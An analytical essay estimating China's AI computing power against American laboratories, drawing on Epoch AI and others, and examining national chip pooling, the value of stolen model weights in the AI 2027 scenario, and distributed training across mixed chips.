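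Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell the equivalent of about 23 million H100s that year, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, though it assumes Huawei will make more chips. It forecasts 2% for 2027, even if Huawei doubles production to 4 million chips.

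The shortage is mainly of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes little of it. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and 510,000 will depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

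SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has more spare capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 a month. A government could order SMIC to make more processors, but they couldn't be made into finished AI chips without more memory. SMIC also prints transistors only about half as densely as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030.

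Money would not fix this quickly either. Beijing has drafted a $295 billion plan for data centres running on 80% Chinese chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*), but the chip supply limits how fast they can be filled. Smuggled HBM would help more, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

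The number of smuggled finished chips is the largest uncertainty in the domestic stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which report almost 300,000 H100e of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of the smuggling, which gives 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000 H100e.

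Blending the two estimates gives 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The assumed detection rate runs from 10% to 80%, and the evidence does little to narrow that range. New cases can shift the estimates a lot. After American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

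In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest smuggling cases, the difference of about $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 to 200,000 H100e. Some of these chips may already be counted in the known cases, so they can't simply be added to the 660,000.

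### Who owns America's chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of that in its own TPU chips. Meta had the equivalent of 2.3 million, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had about 7 million. The evidence for individual companies is indirect, because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its customers. Epoch AI used analysts' estimates and the companies' spending to attribute about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google.

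The laboratories that train the leading models use much less than this. In figures from 9 September 2026, the most recent for individual laboratories, Epoch AI puts the five largest at a combined 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The figure for OpenAI is the most certain because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. The figure for Anthropic is based partly on an internal memo from its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips among frontier models, recommendation systems and, at Google, cloud customers.

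The table gives each holder's share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, but some of those chips weren't running yet. If 16 million were running, as Epoch AI assumes when it allows three months for installation, each laboratory's share of working chips would be a quarter higher. OpenAI's share would be 11% instead of 9%.

| End of 2025 | H100e (90% range) | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
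| **China** | | |
| Legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei chips | just over 1M | just over 5% |
| All chips inside the country | 1.8M–2.0M | 9–10% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8M–3.0M | 14–15% |
| **American owners** | | |
| Five largest cloud companies | about 14M | 71% |
| of which Google | about 5M | 25% |
| of which Meta | 2.3M | 10–12% |
| **American laboratories, by use** | | |
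| OpenAI | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | 5% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62M (0.55M–0.70M) | 3% |
| All five laboratories | 6.1M | 31% |

The table's rows overlap. Most of the computing power the laboratories use belongs to the cloud companies listed above them, and chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia may appear under an American owner. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers on chips that aren't counted under either laboratory in the table. Epoch AI thinks including these chips would add roughly 25% to each laboratory's total.

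### One country against one laboratory

At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in China had about the same rated computing power as the chips OpenAI alone was using. The five big American laboratories together had about three times as much as China, and the American cloud companies owned at least seven times as much. In AI 2027, the Chinese collective starts with half of the country's chips. If China had pooled that share at the end of 2025, the project would have had about as much computing power as Meta's laboratory, the fourth-largest of the five.

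Pooling looks better if the project only does research. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users, which left about 0.9 million H100e for research and training. A Chinese project with half of China's computing power and no customers would have matched that. OpenAI could respond by cutting its services, but it would lose revenue.

The comparison is also nearly a year old, and China's relative position has almost certainly worsened since. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI interprets as another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e. If China adds Huawei's expected output, a little from other makers and as many smuggled chips as in 2025, the whole country will have 3 to 3.5 million H100e at home by then, about half as much as OpenAI. A million legally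 imported H200s would narrow this gap but leave most of it.

Demand inside China is growing too. ChinaTalk's middle scenario assumes that use of AI grows fivefold in 2026. China would then need 11 million H100e by the end of the year, far more than any of these sources could supply, so chips that were idle in 2025 may be in use by the time a government wants them.

### AI 2027's figures against the count

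The forecast of 3 million H100e for mid-2026 looks fairly accurate. Adding half of Huawei's expected 2026 output and six months of smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring the stock inside China to about 2.4 to 2.7 million. Rented chips would bring the total above 3 million, but in AI 2027, China moves its hardware to a guarded site at home, where rented chips are no use.

The total in AI 2027's forecast is more accurate than its parts. AI 2027 forecast two million Huawei 910C chips in the year to mid-2026 and rated each at 0.4 of an H100. Huawei probably made a little over half that many AI chips, but ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, rates a 910C at 0.77 of an H100, so the differences roughly cancel out. The forecast of 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips is very close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for 2025. AI 2027 also forecast 250,000 H100e of weaker chips imported legally, but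 far less seems to have arrived because sales of the H20 had stopped.

The 12% share is too high because the rest of the world bought more chips than Dean expected. He forecast that all makers would produce 25 million H100e in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. If the world's stock has grown as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it tripled, it passed 34 million H100e around the middle of the year, compared with the 25 million that AI 2027's figures imply. The chips China has at home would then be 7% to 8% of the total.

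Dean forecast that the leading American company would have 9% of 18 million H100e in the months around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million, which was close to the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI had. If OpenAI has kept quadrupling its computing power each year, it had around 3.5 million by mid-2026. A Chinese collective with half the national stock would have had 1.2 to 1.35 million, giving OpenAI a lead of about 2.7 to 1. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the same lead over DeepCent in August 2027, after China has spent more than a year pooling its chips.

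## How much faster would the combined project go?

A state that pools its country's chips doesn't get the full use of them. It can move only some of them to the project, and the project may run those less efficiently than a single firm runs its own. So:

usable pool = national stock × commandable share × relative utilisation

Relative utilisation is the pool's utilisation divided by that of a well-run single firm. If the firm gets 40% of its chips' rated performance and the pool gets 32%, relative utilisation is 80%.

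Without pooling, the country's best hope would be its largest firm working alone. Dividing the pool by that firm's computing power gives the gain, and the national stock cancels out:

gain from pooling = (commandable share × relative utilisation) ÷ largest firm's share of the national stock

Suppose the state can command 75% of the chips, relative utilisation is 80%, and the largest firm has 25% of the national stock. The pool is then worth 60% of the stock, and the gain is 0.60 ÷ 0.25, or 2.4.

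The gain from pooling depends heavily on the largest firm's share of national AI computing power, which no public source gives for China. A pool with 60% of the national stock would have 4 times as much computing power as the largest firm if that firm held 15%, and 1.5 times as much if it held 40%. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 gives China's four biggest technology companies 8% of the world's AI computing power and the whole country 13%, which implies that the largest firm would have at least roughly 15% of the national stock. On those figures, the pool couldn't have much more than four times the largest firm's computing power.

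Pooling can also leave a state with less usable computing power than the largest firm had alone. With the same largest firm and the same relative utilisation, this happens if the state commands less than 31% of the chips.

The formula counts all of the firm's chips, including those used to recommend videos. If the firm uses only half of them for frontier AI, the project gets 4.8 times as much computing power as the firm's researchers had. A factor of two in that increase comes from stopping the firm's other work, which it could do without a pool. Dean expects shifting chips to frontier AI to matter a great deal in China. He estimated that only 20% of the AI computing power China used in late 2024 went to developing advanced AI, and he forecast 90% for the end of 2027.

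### The scenario's figures and today's

In August 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent uses about 6.2 million H100e, which is 75% of China's stock of about 8.3 million. OpenBrain has about 16.7 million, twice China's whole stock and 2.7 times what DeepCent uses.

This assumes relative utilisation of 100%. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the stolen model fixes most of DeepCent's efficiency problems within about a month. At 80% relative utilisation, OpenBrain's lead would be 3.3 to 1. But Dean's supplement to the same scenario puts the leading company's average for that quarter at only 12 million H100e, which would cut the lead to 1.9 to 1.

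The table repeats the calculation with current estimates, keeping the hypothetical 75% and 80%. Its last row gives the break-even stock, which is the number of chips China would need at home for its pool to match all of OpenAI's computing power. The 2026 figures for OpenAI assume it keeps quadrupling its computing power each year.

| | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China (H100e) | 1.8M–2.0M | 2.4M–2.7M | 3.0M–3.5M |
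| Usable pool, at 60% of the stock | 1.1M–1.2M | 1.4M–1.6M | 1.8M–2.1M |
| OpenAI (H100e) | 1.74M | about 3.5M | about 7M |
| OpenAI's lead over the pool | 1.5–1.6 | 2.2–2.4 | 3.3–3.9 |
| Lead if only half of OpenAI's chips do research | 0.7–0.8 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Break-even stock | 2.9M | 5.8M | 11.7M |

The pool has modestly more computing power than OpenAI's research chips alone at the end of 2025, but little more than half as much a year later.

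Uncertainty about China's stock matters most for the first column. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs up to 1.6 million H100e. At the top of that range, China would have had about 2.9 million H100e at home at the end of 2025, just enough to break even. Chinese figures suggest a smaller stock. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that corresponds to about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 2.8 million in 2028. With 1 million, the pool would have had about a third of OpenAI's computing power.

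Pooling raises a country's usable computing power only once, while the gap with the leading company keeps growing. In the table, China's stock grows about 1.7-fold during 2026 and OpenAI's grows fourfold, so OpenAI's lead more than doubles in a year. If pooling gave China a 2.4-fold gain, the gap would return to its original size in about twelve months. In Dean's forecast, the gap grows more slowly. The leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year and China's grows 2.25-fold, the same rate as the world's, so the gain would last about two years.

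### From chips to research pace

A project with twice the chips doesn't necessarily do research twice as fast. Economists describe the relation between inputs and results with a production function, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote one for AI research:

rate of improvement in algorithms = *θ* × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>

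*A* is the quality of today's algorithms, and φ sets whether further improvements get easier or harder to find as *A* rises. *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the research labour, and *F* combines the two into research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and if it is below 1, some effort is wasted when more people or machines work in parallel. *θ* is a constant.

The behavior of *F* depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing better experiments or running them at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, ideas pile up untested and the shortage of chips limits progress. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

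When AI does the research, though, labour also depends on chips. If two projects have the same model and divide their chips in the same way, the one with 2.7 times fewer chips runs 2.7 times fewer automated researchers and experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that multiplying both inputs by the same factor multiplies *F* by that factor, so the smaller project's research effort is 2.7 times lower whatever σ is. Its pace is lower by a factor of 2.7<sup>λ</sup>.

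AI 2027 allows a rough estimate of this exponent. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 2.7 times as many chips as DeepCent and works twice as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. Their research speed-ups, 25x for OpenBrain and 10x for DeepCent, imply about 0.9.

These values are only indicative. DeepCent is running the stolen Agent-2 with further training, while OpenBrain has Agent-3, so part of the difference in pace comes from the models, and the true exponent on chips would be lower. A research speed-up also compares each project with itself working without AI, so the ratio of 10 to 25 is a poor measure of relative pace. If OpenBrain has only the 12 million H100e in Dean's supplement, both exponents are above 1, which the production function doesn't allow. The figures also come from the forecasters' judgement and are too imprecise to rely on heavily.

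Still, 0.7 to 0.9 is a reasonable range to try. In that range, a 2.4-fold gain in computing power makes research 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast. At the end of 2026, a pooled Chinese project with a model as good as OpenAI's would work at about 30% to 40% of OpenAI's pace. The largest Chinese firm alone, with the same model, would manage about 15% to 25%.

### Do experiments limit progress?

How well research labour can substitute for computing power matters again when one grows without the other. A theft has this effect because it supplies research labour but no chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that experiments remain a severe limit even in September 2027, when OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model better at AI research than any human.

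Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that period. If laboratories respond to such a change by shifting their budgets heavily towards computing power, that suggests the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which means a laboratory short of chips could still make a lot of progress with more or better researchers.

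They then tried a version based on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best model. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet laboratories spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this version extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

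The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They point out that this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which could badly distort the second result.

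The value of σ determines whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, runaway progress is possible only when φ is above 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off. They find that implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway progress requires only that φ + λ > 1, a much weaker condition.

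Forethought, a research organisation, has studied this kind of software-driven acceleration in several reports. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to one of them, by Eth and Davidson, for an extreme version that they find "strikingly plausible". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the same report for the finding that past progress in software doesn't suggest that better algorithms alone make further improvements come ever faster. For improvements to keep speeding up, AI has to do some of the research itself.

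In this newer paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier estimates inconclusive. They try to get around the problem by examining how much more productive research becomes as models improve. To measure improvement, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating, with no growth in chips or staff, if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

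Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey at Anthropic, engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

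Below the 15% threshold, a thief can't count on the stolen model to keep speeding up its own development, and progress still depends on adding chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues warn that above the threshold, small differences in technical skill between developers could become large ones. Crossing it wouldn't obviously help a thief with fewer chips, because the victim would cross it too, probably earlier.

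Stolen algorithms could also help a project less if it has less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues draw on work by Gundlach and others showing that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In their extreme case, better algorithms stop helping beyond a point set by the computing power available for training, and the best achievable model depends on the square of that computing power. A project with 2.7 times less computing power than its rival would then face a limit seven times lower, however many of the rival's methods it had stolen. The real effect is surely weaker.

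### What the theft adds and what pooling adds

A simple example shows how much the speedup depends on σ. Suppose experiments and research labour carry equal weight in a Chinese firm's production function, and set λ to 1 to leave out the waste from parallel work. Stealing a model multiplies the firm's research labour by ten. Pooling multiplies its chips by 2.4 but leaves its staff unchanged. With both, the project can also run 2.4 times as many copies of the stolen model. The table gives research effort as a multiple of the firm's starting level.

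| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Theft alone | Pooling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.1 |

The gain from theft alone ranges from nothing to almost fivefold, with Whitfill and Wu's two estimates giving the lowest and highest values. The effect of pooling is much more predictable. Once the project has the stolen model, pooling multiplies its effort by 2.4 in every row, because the extra chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments. If the state merged the firms' staff in proportion to their chips, pooling without theft would also multiply effort by 2.4 in every row.

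The example assumes that the stolen model can do all the work of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that if some tasks still need people, and doing more of the other tasks can't easily make up for them, research capacity has an upper limit even with unlimited computing power. The limit is *L* ÷ (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>, where *L* is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, a model that can do half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and one that can do 90% raises it at most 100-fold. A project near this limit would gain little from more chips. But the limit rises in proportion to the number of human researchers, so bringing the country's best people together would still help.

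At Cunningham and colleagues' 9% per point, a stolen model that scores five points more than the thief's own would make research roughly 1.5 times as productive. It would have to score ten points more to match a 2.4-fold gain from pooling, and ten points is over 60% of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The 9% is probably too high, so pooling looks like the larger gain for a country whose own models are good.

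In AI 2027 the two are closer. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have made China's research nearly 50% faster. In February 2027, DeepCent's own model is six months behind OpenBrain's, so it would presumably have multiplied DeepCent's research speed by between 1.5 and 2, about the speed-up OpenBrain had in August 2026. The stolen Agent-2 raises that multiplier to 3, making DeepCent's research 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it would have been without the theft.

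That may be too high. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecasting model from the same group, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did. Much of the change comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before then. Agent-2 belongs to that earlier stage because it is good at research engineering but can't yet replace the engineers, so by the newer estimates a thief would gain less from it.

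### What does a close follower gain?

China may not need to steal much. Its companies publish some of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and train further. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was competitive with o1, which OpenAI had released only the month before. A country one month behind would gain very little from stolen weights and would run large political risks to get them.

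Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that release dates understate the gap. OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months, and presumably had an unreleased model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. A thief who gets into a company's servers can take its best internal model, so the relevant gap is between that model and the thief's own.

In AI 2027, the gap between OpenBrain's internal models and publicly released ones grows. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 because the model is dangerous and the company wants to use its chips for research. In July 2027, its American rivals release models that only approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. In such a world, Chinese companies that keep up by studying public models and papers would fall behind, and theft would become more valuable as releases became rarer.

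Anthropic's rate of progress gives a rough estimate of how much a thief would gain from the hidden gap today. Anthropic took at most 19 months to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or roughly a point a month. At 9% more research productivity per point, a thief whose own models are three months behind the victim's best internal model would become about 30% more productive by stealing that model. A thief six months behind would gain about 70%. The theft would match a 2.4-fold increase in computing power from pooling if the thief were about ten months behind.

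So the objection is largely right for now, even if the best internal models are several months ahead of the public ones. That could change quickly, because the objection depends on how much research each point of capability is worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers choose what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If the next few points of capability took a model from assisting researchers to replacing them, a lead of a few months would be worth much more than 70%.

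### How stolen weights lose their value

The victim keeps training new models after the theft, and in AI 2027 it does so very fast. The table compares OpenBrain's speed-up with that of an Agent-2 that the thief runs in its original form.

| 2027 | OpenBrain's speed-up | Unchanged Agent-2's speed-up as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 100% |
| March | 4 | 75% |
| June | 10 | 30% |
| August | 25 | 12% |
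| September | 50 | 6% |

The unchanged copy loses half its relative value about every three months at first, and later in little more than one month. If models improve by one point a month and each point is worth 9%, as estimated for today's models, halving would take about eight months. If the thief is a close follower, the copy loses value even faster relative to what the thief could have built alone. A country three months behind would have built an equally good model about three months after the theft.

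DeepCent keeps training its copy and reaches a speed-up of 10 by August. Without the theft, if it had stayed six months behind, its speed-up would have been only 3. Some of the difference comes from the stolen design of Agent-3 rather than from the weights.

Pooling would make the gain from a theft last longer, because the thief would fall behind again more slowly. Suppose the theft brings the thief level with the victim, and afterwards the thief works at a fraction *r* of the victim's pace. It then falls behind by 1 − *r* months every month, so a thief that was originally *m* months behind is back where it started after *m* ÷ (1 − *r*) months. With AI 2027's 2.7-to-1 lead in chips and an exponent of 0.7, *r* is about 0.5, and a six-month lag returns after a year. Without the 2.4-fold gain from pooling, *r* would be about 0.27, and the lag would return after eight months, about four months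 sooner.

This is probably too pessimistic about followers. If pace depended only on chips, DeepSeek should have fallen further behind OpenAI every month, since it had a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power. Instead, it released a model competitive with o1. Followers learn from published work and from the leader's products, and they avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. If improvements get harder to find, the leader runs into the harder ones first. These advantages help a follower stay close, but they shrink as it approaches the leader, and they would shrink further if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

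If a project takes three months to get the stolen weights running well on its chips, then at today's rate of progress the copy will have lost nearly a quarter of its value relative to the victim's newest model. At the rate in the first months of the AI 2027 scenario, it will have lost about half.

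## Can scattered and mixed chips work as one?

A million chips spread over fifty data centres aren't equivalent to a million chips in one machine, because chips in a large training run constantly depend on each other's results and stand idle until those arrive. A pool loses performance if slow links connect its sites, or if its chips come from makers whose software doesn't work together. The estimates so far include a discount for poor utilisation but otherwise treat the chips in a pool as interchangeable.

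### How engineers split a training run

Training GPT-4 on a single H100 at 30% utilisation would have taken about 2,000 years. Engineers divide this kind of work among thousands of chips, usually by combining three methods.

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large tables of weights. In a split *within layers* (tensor parallelism), several chips each hold part of every table and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts two such exchanges per layer each time data passes forward through the model. That adds up to hundreds per training step, so this split only works among neighbouring chips with very fast links.

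In a split *by layers* (pipeline parallelism), one group of chips holds the first layers, the next group holds the following ones, and each group passes its results to the next. Much less data travels, but groups sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and the slowest group limits the speed of the whole pipeline.

In a split *by data* (data parallelism), each site has a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. At the end of each step, the sites combine the weight changes they have computed. This is the only exchange in the step, but it covers every weight.

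Splitting by layers and splitting by data can both work over long distances. *CrossPipe* (2025) argues that splitting by layers is the most feasible method between data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan to split by data between sites and use all three methods inside each one. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 by data across nearby buildings.

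DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, shows how much the link between sites matters. Its training took about 235,000 steps. The table gives the time the exchanges alone would take if two sites split the data and each sent and received a 32-bit number for every weight at each step.

| Link between the sites | One exchange | All 235,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second (a company's internet connection) | 72 minutes | 32 years |
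| 70 gigabits a second | 10 minutes | 4.6 years |
| 6 million gigabits a second (a large bundle of dedicated fibre) | 0.03 seconds | 2 hours |

The middle row is the speed that China Mobile, a state telecom operator, claims to have reached over 5,000 km, according to *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (张, 2025). The bottom row includes the 24 milliseconds that light needs to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. Distance itself therefore slows the work very little, and a government can buy bandwidth.

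The fast link comes from Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American power plant sites. Each exchange would take 0.22 seconds and each step nearly 5 seconds, so the exchanges would add less than 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The design has not been built, and Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites where they can get the power, because long links add engineering work and more things that can fail.

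### Which work can be scattered

Large training runs are only part of what an AI project does. Much of the rest needs few exchanges between sites.

Reinforcement learning is a good example of work that scattered sites can share. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the better ones more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, use a lot of chip time but don't depend on each other. They can come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, so sites can generate them while new weights are on the way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) identifies INTELLECT-2 as the largest scattered run of this kind. More than 800 machines produced rollouts for a model with 32 billion weights, and generating them took four times as much computing power as the training.

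The table sets each kind of work beside Dean's forecast of how the leading company will divide its computing power in late 2027.

| Work | Share | What travels between sites | How well it scatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 20% | Changes to every weight, every few seconds | Poorly without very fast links |
| Artificial training data | 22% | Finished text, and sometimes new weights | Very well |
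| Rollouts | Not given separately | Scored attempts, and new weights every few updates | Very well |
| Research experiments | 35% | Code and results | Well if small, poorly if close to the size of the best model |
| Automated researchers | 6% | Messages, code and new weights | Well |

Sending out new weights is manageable too. The 5-terabyte model in Dean's example would take 67 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

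On these figures, only about a fifth of the project's computing power, plus whatever it uses for the largest experiments, has to work as one machine. For DeepCent in August 2027, with 6.2 million H100e, that fifth is about 1.2 million H100e.

AI 2027 is therefore realistic in giving each campus one task, and its American company, OpenBrain, works in much the same way. In March 2027, OpenBrain has three huge data centres running copies of Agent-2 to produce training data, and two more updating the weights. Its campuses are spread across the country and connected by billions of dollars' worth of fibre.

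Security is a better reason than distance for Kokotajlo and colleagues to leave small, scattered clusters out of China's pool, because every site that runs the stolen model holds a copy of its weights. Distance alone is a weak reason, since a site with a few hundred chips can produce rollouts as long as it has enough memory for the model.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers have also found ways to train one model over slow links. The best known is DiLoCo, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, apply the average to a shared version and start again from there. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 32 years in the DeepSeek example shrink to about three and a half weeks.

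The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model learns a little less from the same data. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power for training by 1.5, a loss of about a third, and that the loss grows with more sites. If large training runs use a fifth of the project's computing power, a loss of that size would equal about 7% of the project's total.

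Newer versions seem to do better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google team's method that lets sites train without waiting for each other. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and favors sites that have processed more data. Models of up to 9 billion weights, trained on eight groups of chips, scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of just 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026).

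Splitting a run this way also helps very large machines cope with chip failures. If each chip fails once a year, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In the Google team's simulation of this, a conventional run spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue on fewer chips, compared with 88% for a run split into eight independent groups. A project with unreliable domestic chips might therefore want to split its training even if it had them all in one place.

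Nobody has shown that any of this works at frontier scale. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats the loss of quality from averaging as a central limitation. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which lets sites agree only approximately to save time, covers models of up to about a billion weights. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the public internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than Grok 4, xAI's leading model at the time. Small companies and volunteers with few chips do most of this work, which explains much of the gap. Epoch AI thinks runs at frontier scale are probably feasible.

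Experiments with dedicated links have used bigger models. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across data centres that Epoch AI describes as two sites 1,000 km apart. China Telecom says it trained one with 177 billion weights on 1,024 chips over 500 km of installed fibre (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*). Zhang (2025), in *GeoPipe*, split a model by layers across data centres with Huawei chips and cut idle time by up to 79% by sending data while the chips were calculating. These tests suggest that China could train a model across distant sites, but China Telecom used only about a thousand chips, while a frontier run uses hundreds of thousands.

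### Mixing different makes of chip

China's pool would contain several generations of Nvidia chips, along with chips from Huawei and smaller Chinese makers. Each maker supplies its own library for moving data between chips, and *HetCCL* (2026) explains that these libraries don't work across a mixed cluster. Even Huawei's 910B comes in several variants, and *ETH* (2026) uses three of them to test ways of dividing training among chips that differ in speed, memory and communication.

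Tang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built a common software layer for four makes of chip. They had to check the arithmetic as well as the connections, because each make adds numbers in a different order and gets slightly different results. In a test with a 20-billion-parameter model, the training error on the four makes differed from that on Nvidia's A100 by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%, which they considered acceptable.

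They then trained a model with 100 billion weights on 1,024 chips of all four makes, dividing the model's layers among the chips. The mixed cluster was up to 16% faster than they would have expected from the same chips in single-make clusters. The gain presumably came from matching the work to the chips, since one make had 96 gigabytes of memory but was slow, while another was almost three times as fast but had only 32 gigabytes.

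*MemX* (2026) gives an example where the match is much worse. Chip X has 32 gigabytes of memory and a rated speed 1.17 times that of chip Y, which has 64 gigabytes. In real training, X is about 1.9 times as fast as Y because its software is more mature. To keep both chips busy, X should take 21 of the model's 32 layers, but the split that fits their memory gives it only 8. Y then has to process 24 layers instead of 11, so each step takes more than twice as long.

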